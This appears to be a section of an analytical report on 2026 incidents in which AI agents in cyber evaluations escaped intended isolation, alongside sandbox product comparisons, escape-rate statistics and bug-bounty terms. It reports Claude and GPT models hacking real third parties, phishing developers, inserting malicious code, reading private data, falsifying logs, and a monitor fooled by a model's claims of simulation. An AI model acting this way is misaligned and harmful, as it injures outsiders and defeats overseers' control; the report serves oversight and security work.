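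Woodward's last point is slightly overstated, because readers can compare the post with what Anthropic published. Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which contradicts Irregular's "single evaluation scenario". Irregular's description fits the clash of names, but not the malicious software or the research model's scan.

The Record also reports that Irregular did not say whether it had told the affected third parties. The version on Irregular's website says they were notified, but it gives no dates or numbers, so outsiders learn little from it.

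Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing such access was a matter of "basic control measures".

### How Anthropic's search grew from 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

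Anthropic began looking through its records after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of them. It had AI agents do the searching because it wanted to disclose quickly.

The agents missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August, while collecting material for METR's review, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's first count was therefore wrong, and the company found the error partly because outsiders were about to look at the same records.

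The fourth incident happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest one in the July report. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going, and seven more attempts also failed. The model then reached the internet, took over an outside party's system and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget. Anthropic's report attributes the environment to an unnamed partner, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies as Irregular.

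Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out less severe incidents.

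This is much better evidence than the July count, because the first stage did not depend on anyone's belief about which tests were isolated. The second stage is less certain. Anthropic tested one of its existing AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that as true. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers in the large search could have made the same mistake, though they did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

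Other evaluators also had reason to check their records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update. Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for that update before relying on the initial result.

### From an operational failure to misaligned behaviour

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents twice in six weeks. The main question was whether the models had behaved reasonably given what they had been told, or had been misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions.

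| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's explanation | What it said about Claude's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | Claude believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated |
| 31 August | An operational failure and two alignment problems | Claude may have interpreted the evidence so that it could keep this belief |
| 9 September | A configuration error that exposed serious misaligned behaviour | Claude's reasoning was biased, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real |

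By September, Anthropic had named the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It also wrote that its July claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong to be "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The new explanation rests mainly on experiments with the transcripts. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5, piece by piece, the evidence that the model had encountered during its run. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model was evidently able to recognise evidence of real systems, but did so much less often once it was pursuing a plan.

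Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the run, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly said that the machine was on the public internet. This result is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, which implies that better information should have changed what the model did.

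Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In restarted runs, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. The rate fell to about 23% when the site carried a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator gave a direct instruction.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic restarted that model from the same moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three cases is somewhat stronger evidence of good behaviour, but it would take similar experiments to know how far to rely on it.

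Anthropic also identified one of its own training decisions as a possible cause. It had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible when it trained Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake.

The September account is more credible than the July one because it has more evidence and is worse for Anthropic. In the July account, Anthropic mostly blamed a setup that another company had built. Irregular wrote in August that the clash of names revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, but Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7, which was involved in that incident, suggest otherwise.

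Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. On 31 August it wrote that its internal security had not contributed to them, because they took place in a third party's environment. That is fair about its own network, but Anthropic wrote the false assurance in the prompt and had acknowledged in July that both companies could have checked the connections and logs more carefully.

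### The UK AI Security Institute left its connection open on purpose

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident that news coverage often grouped with Irregular's. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would, and had not claimed that they were isolated.

AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it set this limit only by instruction. It listed those networks in the prompt and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI regards this omission as a possible contributing cause.

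Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to The Record, Mythos 5 invented online identities, tried to trick real developers with phishing emails and put malicious code into a genuine software project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events AISI identified. AISI told The Record that no harm had occurred, while Anthropic writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements may be true, since a developer who receives a phishing email is affected even if the attack fails.

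AISI's monitoring worked much better than Irregular's. The tests began on 25 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's open connection went unnoticed from January, when the fourth Anthropic incident took place, until late July. AISI also published the number of incidents, the models involved and the detection times. Woodward could have used the same information from Irregular. AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

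### What Anthropic asked evaluators to do

On 31 August Anthropic announced rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks. It had paused outside cyber tests after the incidents and resumed them under these rules, which it says it also follows.

Evaluators should verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. By default, it should connect only to the service that runs the model. Evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.

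This is the practice most likely to have prevented the Irregular incidents. The attacks were so rare that someone could have read thousands of transcripts without finding one, but a test can find an open connection whether or not a model uses it. Because some of the models went through other machines, the evaluator would need to test from every machine in the exercise, not only the one where the model starts.

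In three of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude went looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Checking at the start that the task is possible would help, but it would not have caught every case, since the research model's target shut down automatically partway through the run. A reliable way to quit would also help. When Anthropic restarted the research model with permission to abandon a broken task, the model quit every time within four steps of losing its target. The August list does not include a way to quit.

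Anthropic now recommends stating the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone makes a mistake in the setup, but the statement of fact becomes false and may then lead the model to treat whatever it can reach as simulated.

However, an instruction can become less effective during a long run. In restarted runs, 90% of Mythos 5's attempts stopped immediately when a reminder of the scope was the last thing in its context, but only 40% stopped when the reminder came three steps earlier. The Irregular runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence in the opening prompt would be a weak substitute for blocking internet access.

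An automated monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic reports that its newest monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. That does make it hard to judge whether a particular attack is allowed. It matters much less in a test that is meant to have no internet access, where any traffic to a public address is a sign that something has gone wrong.

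These practices are sensible, but evaluators mostly have to check their own compliance. Anthropic promised in July to check its vendors more rigorously, but the August list doesn't explain how. Anthropic also reviewed its own recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tools to reach outside systems, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

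OpenAI promised a similar review of how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and monitoring. Irregular said it would publish a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI planned to contribute to it.

### METR's review

Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, and announced a signed agreement on 9 September. The terms are more generous than those METR had for its six days at OpenAI. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR will examine all four incidents, including the one with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied only briefly.

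If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On 23 November, the list of updates from METR (2026) contained no report on the incidents. This is weak evidence that the review was still unpublished, because the list also leaves out METR's August report on OpenAI.

METR can check Anthropic's revised diagnosis against the transcripts, but it may be less able to explain the open internet connection. The access Anthropic describes covers its own records and staff, and it does not mention Irregular's network settings, logs or engineers. METR would probably need access to these to establish who opened the connection, whether anyone intended it, and why nobody tested it.

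## Independent tests and comparisons of agent sandboxes

Customers choosing between sandboxes can rarely find tests that compare them under the same conditions. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of the environments in which agents run code, and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

The study by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, dated 24 May 2026, comes closest to an independent comparison of agent sandboxes. It compares five products on six measures, including how quickly they adopt fixes, and finds that some are slow to do so.

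### Five products and six measures

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran all five products on the same server with default settings. Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox run an agent's code in microVMs, gVisor uses its substitute kernel, and Daytona uses ordinary containers. They assumed an operator that runs hostile code on its own machines and shares them with nobody else. They measured properties that should make a break-out harder or easier, but did not attempt one. Some measurements came from running harmless checks inside the sandboxes, and others from reading source code and public records.

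| | Arrakis | E2B | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky system features within reach, of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Facts about the host that leaked, of 28 checked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Extra protections the operator cannot add, of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Published flaws in the isolation software, May 2024 to May 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Of these, actual or potential escapes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
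| Isolation software kept up to date | No | No, if self-hosted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public fuzzing | Written but not run | None | None | Continuous | Narrow |

The first row is part of a measurement of attack surface, which is everything on the host that code in the sandbox can reach and might exploit. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured this in several ways, two of which gave opposite results for Arrakis. They ran a small data-analysis program 100 times in each product and counted the kinds of request that the isolation software made to the host's kernel. Arrakis made the fewest, 8, and Daytona made the most, 62. They also checked which of 14 system features linked to past attacks a program inside the sandbox could reach. Arrakis exposed the most, 12.

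The second count is hard to compare between microVMs and containers. A program in a microVM normally reaches the microVM's own kernel first, while a program in Daytona's container reaches the host's kernel, so access to the same feature is more dangerous in Daytona. The count is more useful for comparing the three microVM products, of which E2B did clearly better than the other two. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also caution that a program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it.

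Leaks can help an agent choose an attack, though they do not themselves let it out of the sandbox. Daytona revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which identify the machine for as long as they stay in it. The 28 checks mostly cover hardware and operating-system details, and other leaks can matter more. When AISI let an agent explore a sandbox with restricted network access, the agent worked out AISI's name, the operator's full name and a timeline of AISI's research.

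The third row covers seven standard Linux protections that an operator might want to add, such as a filter on requests to the kernel. Daytona's code rules out five of them. For the other products, the researchers mostly inferred from the source code that an operator could add the protections, and did not check that the sandbox would still work with them.

#### Vulnerability history and patching

How the products rank by vulnerability history depends on which flaws we count. Cloud Hypervisor, which Arrakis uses, and Firecracker, which E2B uses, had fewer published flaws than gVisor. But none of gVisor's three flaws allowed an escape, while all four in runc, which Daytona uses, did. These counts leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 for all five isolation programs together. Many more of those kernel flaws matter to Daytona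 than to the others, because its containers share the host's kernel.

A sandbox's good security record can also change quickly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov originally wrote in their method that nobody had published an escape from Firecracker. They had to revise the method after two advisories in 2026 described flaws that could let an attacker cross Firecracker's boundary, although neither advisory demonstrated a full takeover of a host.

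The comparison leaves microsandbox out of its ranking on this measure. Microsandbox's isolation software, libkrun, had no published flaws, but it also had no public fuzzing, and the comparison found no academic study of it. It says the most likely explanation for the lack of published flaws is that nobody has looked for them.

The outdated versions in Arrakis and self-hosted E2B lacked important fixes. E2B's default version had gone at least 44 days without a fix for one of the two Firecracker flaws. Arrakis lacked the fixes for both of Cloud Hypervisor's published flaws, although Cloud Hypervisor's developers had released 12 versions since Arrakis last updated.

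gVisor's developers usually fix a flaw first and publish a CVE much later. For four recent flaws, the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the CVE. Users who update regularly benefit from this. Users who wait for an advisory before updating could have run a flawed version for well over a year.

#### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. Google fuzzes gVisor continuously and publishes the results. Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automated checks only confirm that the programs compile. An outside reviewer found one of Cloud Hypervisor's serious flaws by hand, in a component that these programs cover.

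Andronchik and Lokhmakov expected to find extensive fuzzing of Firecracker but found none in public. AWS may well do it privately, so this row, which is based on what developers publish, could understate their testing.

The researchers also traced how five of the published flaws were discovered and found none credited to a fuzzer. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because a flaw that a fuzzer finds and developers quietly fix may never get a CVE. The published flaws are therefore disproportionately the ones that fuzzers missed.

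### Why the study gives no overall ranking

Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine the six measures into one score, because operators with different concerns would weight them differently. Instead, they ask four questions about each product: how well it resists escape, how little it reveals about the host, whether the operator can add protections, and whether fixes arrive promptly. No product clearly passes all four. Only gVisor clearly passes on escape. Microsandbox clearly passes on the other three, but the researchers warn against calling it "best overall" because so little is known about its flaws.

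The researchers chose the pass marks themselves, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. They also come close to breaking their own rule when they call gVisor's security the strongest of the five "on five of six axes". Their results put gVisor behind all three microVM products on both leaks and added protections.

The most important omission is network controls, which the researchers postponed testing, along with the handling of credentials and several other settings. Network controls failed in Claude Code, in Vercel's sandbox and in OpenAI's test environment. A product could do well on all six measures and still let an agent send a customer's files anywhere. The study also excludes attacks by one customer on another, which matter to anyone who rents a hosted sandbox.

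Public records therefore support narrow comparisons, such as that gVisor had better public fuzzing than Firecracker in May 2026, or that Daytona's default installation had newer isolation software than Arrakis's. They do not establish which product would withstand a capable attacker longest. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the measurements as the products change.

### Matching evidence to a particular claim

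Singh and colleagues propose a way to use mixed evidence of this kind without averaging it. Their framework has fifteen dimensions for assessing the evidence from a sandbox. For any claim about deployment, a reviewer first decides which dimensions the claim depends on. The claim can then be no stronger than the weakest evidence on those dimensions.

Under the weakest-link rule, the missing fix for a possible escape limits the claim that hostile code in a self-hosted E2B sandbox cannot reach the host. An average would look good because E2B leaked nothing in 28 checks and Firecracker allows its own processes only a short list of requests to the host's kernel, but these strengths do not make up for the missing fix. Similarly, Daytona's quick updates would not make up for its shared kernel.

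The rule is sensible, but the result depends on who chooses the necessary dimensions. A vendor could get a flattering result by leaving out the network. Its security claim would then have to exclude the network too, and readers would have to notice that exclusion.

Singh and colleagues' framework also covers cases where the system under test corrupts the test or its records, as when OpenAI's agents falsified the logs of their own commands.

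AISI's guidance for people who test AI agents is more practical. As AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explained in August 2025, its protocol classifies isolation in three separate ways:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all.
- **Host:** how strongly the sandbox protects the machine it runs on.
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can contact.

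A tester then chooses a level for each according to the risk. AISI offers container tools for simpler tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. The program that manages the test runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. At the time, AISI's main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that attack their sandboxes. Its Engineering Playbook, a wider guide released in June 2026, keeps the principle of "matching containment to the risk of the work".

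Assessing host and network isolation separately prevents the common mistake of assuming that a well-isolated host also has restricted network access. In AISI's July tests, the agents had open internet access by design, so even perfect host isolation would not have protected the developers they targeted. A single label for the level of isolation can hide this difference. According to METR's *hardening high risk evals*, users of its testing platform can set isolation to "strict" and then allow every internet domain. That setup may be right for some tests, but reporting only that they ran "under strict isolation" would lead most readers to think network access was restricted.

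AISI's guidance helps people build sandboxes but does not certify that any product works. Official advice for ordinary companies is provisional. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that on 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice recommending sandboxing among other controls, and that formal guidance will replace it.

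### Naming the attacker's ability

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues argue that a test environment for hacking agents "must be more secure than the target being tested". Their example is an agent that runs in a container on an average Linux system and has to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library. The agent may find it easier to escape the container and read the answer.

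OpenAI's July incident closely matches this warning, because the shared package service was easier for the agents to break than the tests were. Abdelnabi and colleagues had drafted their argument before the incident, after a workshop in April.

Their rule is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how secure the environment or the target is. As a rough substitute, they suggest paying for an agent to attack the environment and treating the environment as secure if the agent has not succeeded after spending, for example, $10,000. They accept that this guarantees nothing. If honest solutions cost less than the budget and cheating costs more, a high score is more likely to reflect real ability.

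That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to trust a score, but a weak one for protecting outsiders. XBOW spent about $40,000 on its escape from Chrome, so Chrome's sandbox could have passed a $10,000 test with the same flaws. An agent in a long test may also have far more computing power than the people who checked the sandbox.

Two other tests in 2026 gave agents the explicit task of getting out:

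- Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested models on 18 containers with known weaknesses, and within two months of publication a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached the top of their scale.
- Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber attack a virtual machine on his own computer for the security company Trail of Bits, and counted three escapes, although the first only crashed the host.

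The researchers put the weaknesses in the containers themselves, and Dinaburg tested one computer with particular settings, so neither result means that every container or virtual machine is useless. But both make it hard to interpret a claim that doesn't specify an attacker. For example, "Agents cannot leave this virtual machine" might be true of one model but not of its successor, even if the virtual machine hasn't changed.

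A more useful claim would specify the strongest model that attacked the sandbox, the access that model started with, the time and money available for the attack, and whether testers had switched off the model's usual refusals. If refusals were left on, a sandbox might appear secure because the model refused to attack it.

### What 300 failed attempts establish

Suppose a company names its attacker and reports that 300 attempts produced no escape. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. A larger p would make 300 failures less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the chance per attempt is at most about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

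Companies run agents often enough that even a 1% chance of escape per attempt would matter. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 escapes on average. The true rate could be zero, but the test has not ruled out 1%. Lowering the bound to one escape per 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts with no escape.

Small tests can easily miss rare failures. Irregular gave an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 runs for how often models went wrong in its advanced simulations. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have turned up no failures about 97% of the time.

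The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue for AI agents. Three hundred copies of one model with the same instructions may try much the same ideas and overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case, they all succeed or all fail, so the 300 attempts count as one. One failed attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is at most 95%.

Attempts also stop being independent if agents can share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. A method that one agent discovers could then spread to hundreds. This makes the average number of escapes a poor guide, because there may be none for months and then many at once.

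A different attacker may have a very different chance of success. One attack on Codex failed at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, but Rashidi notes that another succeeded using a single flaw and earned $40,000. The same problem arises when a company releases a better model, because the bound applies only to the model that made the 300 attempts.

A change in configuration can have the same effect. A new network allowlist entry or shared service may open a path that none of the 300 attempts could have used. Even a repair changes the tested system, and OpenAI's agents got out again soon after the company rebuilt its package service.

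A company could reduce these problems by using several models with varied instructions and repeating the test after each important change. The bound would still cover only the kinds of attack those models tried.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and Common Criteria

Vendors often answer questions about security with an audit report or certificate. The three best-known kinds cover different things, and the two a buyer is most likely to see do not test whether an agent can escape the sandbox.

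| | What the outside party examines | What it says about escapes |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether a service company's controls meet general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as privacy | Little; the standard does not require anyone to attack the sandbox |
| ISO 27001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for identifying and managing its security risks | Little, for the same reason |
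| Common Criteria | Whether a particular version of a product meets its written security target | Potentially a lot, if the target covers isolation |

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created SOC 2, and an accounting firm writes each report. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Typical controls include promptly removing a former employee's access and reviewing software changes before release.

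An accredited body issues an ISO 27001 certificate after auditing how an organisation manages security. The organisation defines the scope, so a buyer needs to check that it includes the sandbox service. Auditors may look at whether the organisation has commissioned penetration tests, but the certificate does not include the sandbox's results.

Modal, which rents out sandboxes, says in its security documentation that it has completed a SOC 2 Type 2 audit and that customers can ask for the report. The audit is useful evidence that Modal follows its own security procedures, which customers with sensitive data have good reason to want. It does not establish that code cannot escape from a Modal container.

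A SOC 2 report would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using a Modal sandbox in July, because the weak point was a customer's application. SOC 2 reports usually list controls that customers have to operate themselves, but a buyer who sees only a SOC 2 logo on a website won't see that list.

Common Criteria comes closest to testing isolation. Evaluators examine a named version of a product and search for vulnerabilities that an attacker of a stated strength, from basic to high, could exploit. They judge that strength partly by the time, expertise and equipment an attack would need. Most claims about agent sandboxes don't specify the attacker's strength. But the ratings are based on expertise being scarce, and an AI agent can now supply some of it cheaply. An evaluation also takes months and applies to one version, which suits a hypervisor better than a coding agent that changes every few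 days.

### How often a model misuses a weakened sandbox

Readers can easily mistake a figure about a model's behaviour for a test of isolation. For example, a system card might report that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an older model used files from outside the sandbox in 40% of scenarios and a newer one in 3%.

The drop would be good news about the newer model's behavior, but it would not be evidence that the company's real sandboxes had become stronger, because the weakness was deliberate and the company was measuring how often each model exploited it. In a sandbox without such a weakness, both models would have scored zero.

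The chance of an escape in a given run is roughly the chance that the model tries to escape, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the newer model tried in 3% of 10,000 runs and 1% of its attempts succeeded, there would be 300 attempts and about three escapes. If it tried in every run, there would be about 100 escapes. The same sandbox can therefore have far fewer escapes with a model that rarely tries.

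These numbers only illustrate the relationship. Scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave do not measure how often it would misbehave in ordinary work. An attacker who controls the model's instructions could also make it try far more often, as Anthropic's phishing exercise with Claude Code showed. The user then has to rely on the sandbox, because a low rate of misuse offers little protection.

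A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test. The reported rate could then be too low even for situations that closely resemble the company's scenarios.

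## Bug bounties and legal duties to report for AI agents

The public learned of most of 2026's sandbox failures because a researcher reported a flaw or a company admitted an incident. Bounty terms affect whether researchers report flaws, because they determine what a finder can earn and publish. A few new laws affect whether companies admit incidents, mainly when someone attacks a product that customers already use.

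### What the AI companies pay for

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne. The policy it posted there on 7 May 2026 does not mention sandboxes, so Anthropic decides whether a sandbox escape earns a reward. It has treated at least one reported escape as a vulnerability, a flaw that let Claude Code write outside the project folder.

If a report only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, the company may choose to pay the finder $100. Someone who proves that a promise of isolation is false could therefore earn almost nothing if Anthropic corrects the promise without changing the code, which gives outsiders little reason to check the documentation.

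The policy also makes users responsible for a risk that other vendors have accepted as their own. In the mode that accepts Claude Code's edits automatically, the agent can change any file in the working folder. Anthropic does not consider it a vulnerability if another program later runs one of those files. Most of Pillar's findings about other coding agents involved a similar sequence, and Cursor fixed the ones in its product.

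Under its 2026 rules, Anthropic treats reports about a research preview as "non-core" for the first month after release, and gives them less attention. Claude Code's sandbox began as a research preview, and the first report of the empty-list flaw came 29 days after launch, so that report would have been non-core under these rules.

OpenAI has two public programmes, one of which is a security bounty that began in April 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the bounty's top reward later rose from $20,000 to $100,000. In 2024, Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quoted the bounty's rules, which put running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox out of scope because it was an intended feature. Anyone who claimed to have escaped the sandbox had to provide system information showing where the code ran.

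In March 2026, OpenAI added a safety bounty for harms that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. This scope suits agents better than a traditional list of software flaws. However, an attack must work at least half the time to qualify, and an attacker who targets thousands of users could succeed against many of them with one that works far less often.

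Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let a hostile project run code outside Codex's sandbox. Zero Day Initiative reported it to OpenAI on 24 February. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but rejected the report on 13 April as outside the scope of its bug bounty. Zero Day Initiative replied that it wanted no reward and asked when OpenAI would fix the flaw. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. Zero Day Initiative published on 28 April, with no fix listed.

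A bounty's scope determines which flaws a company pays for, but a flaw outside it can still harm users who have enabled the affected feature. OpenAI may have been right that most Codex users were not exposed to this flaw, but users who had enabled the feature learned about it only because the finder did not depend on OpenAI's money.

Google launched a separate bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives a higher maximum payout and lists Jules, Google's coding agent, among the eligible products.

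| Programme | Does a sandbox escape count? | Top payment | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | Not mentioned | Not stated in the policy | Jailbreaks; automatically accepted edits that other software later runs |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Yes, with proof that code ran outside (2024 rules) | $100,000 | Code that runs inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Access beyond a user's permissions goes to the security bounty | Not stated in the announcement | Jailbreaks; agent hijacks that work less than half the time |
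| Google's AI bounty | Not a separate category in the announcement | $30,000 | Prompt injections and jailbreaks as such |
| Vercel's August challenge | Yes, from the microVM | $50,000 | Escapes from the container inside the microVM |

Vercel's bug bounty terms are the easiest to compare with an isolation claim because they state which boundary an attacker must break and what the attacker starts with, but they applied for only two weeks. Google pays far more for escapes from Chrome or KVM than for anything in its AI bug bounty programme.

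OpenAI offers $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a similar finding. Researchers can know these rewards in advance, but not how much they would be paid under the policy for escaping Claude Code's sandbox.

### Permission to test and to publish

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in the United States and many other countries, so researchers need to know what a company has authorised. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

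Anthropic promises this to researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it alone decides who qualifies. The promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose software Anthropic uses.

Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which it closed on 7 May (Anthropic, 2026), had HackerOne's "gold standard" safe-harbour label. The safe-harbour field is blank in the current bounty's record, so researchers should rely on Anthropic's own wording.

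Google told researchers in early 2025 that its general bounty did not authorise tests of its cloud customers' applications. Sandbox providers face the same limit. For example, permission from Modal to test its platform would not necessarily have covered the customer's application that OpenAI's agents used in July.

Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have written confirmation from the company. It sets no deadline for its reply. It also points researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, which may help if a case stalls.

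Anthropic follows a different rule when its models find flaws in other people's software: it publishes the details once a disclosure window has closed (Anthropic, 2026). *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally does not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Accepting a deadline for its own products too would be fairer.

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI asked researchers to keep vulnerability details confidential until it authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Google has traditionally asked for reasonable advance notice and has usually refused to pay people who published without it. These terms mainly constrain researchers who want the reward or the legal protection that such programmes offer. Project Zero and the Zero Day Initiative set their own disclosure deadlines.

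### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the startup Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems tested several of these terms. The intrusion did not involve a sandbox. Cathedral was founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and sells AI security tools to companies and the US government.

The fullest account in the trade press is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post. Cathedral wrote in a draft report that its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic used. According to the draft, the agents reached meeting records, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models.

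Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both figures could be right if Cathedral counted its "under 12 hours" from when it turned to the business software, but that would leave out the earlier failed attempts.

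Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). This counts in Anthropic's favour, although "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest.

#### Did Cathedral follow the rules?

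Anthropic said that Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that the dispute has not been independently settled.

Under Anthropic's May policy, researchers must do no more than they need to prove a flaw exists. They must not deliberately read stored communications, and must report any data they access. If the same rules applied in October, Cathedral would have to explain why its agents opened Slack messages and meeting records. Citing "best practice" would not fully explain this, because Anthropic's rule may be stricter than common practice.

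Cathedral could argue that it had to open a few records to establish what the systems contained. A company can easily dismiss a report that an attacker "might" reach sensitive data. The number of records Cathedral opened and its reason for opening each one would help settle whether it needed to, and the logs would probably show both.

The charge that Cathedral left out some of its activity is more serious, because Anthropic needs a complete list to know which credentials to replace and whom to notify. Anthropic has not published what was missing, so outsiders cannot judge the charge.

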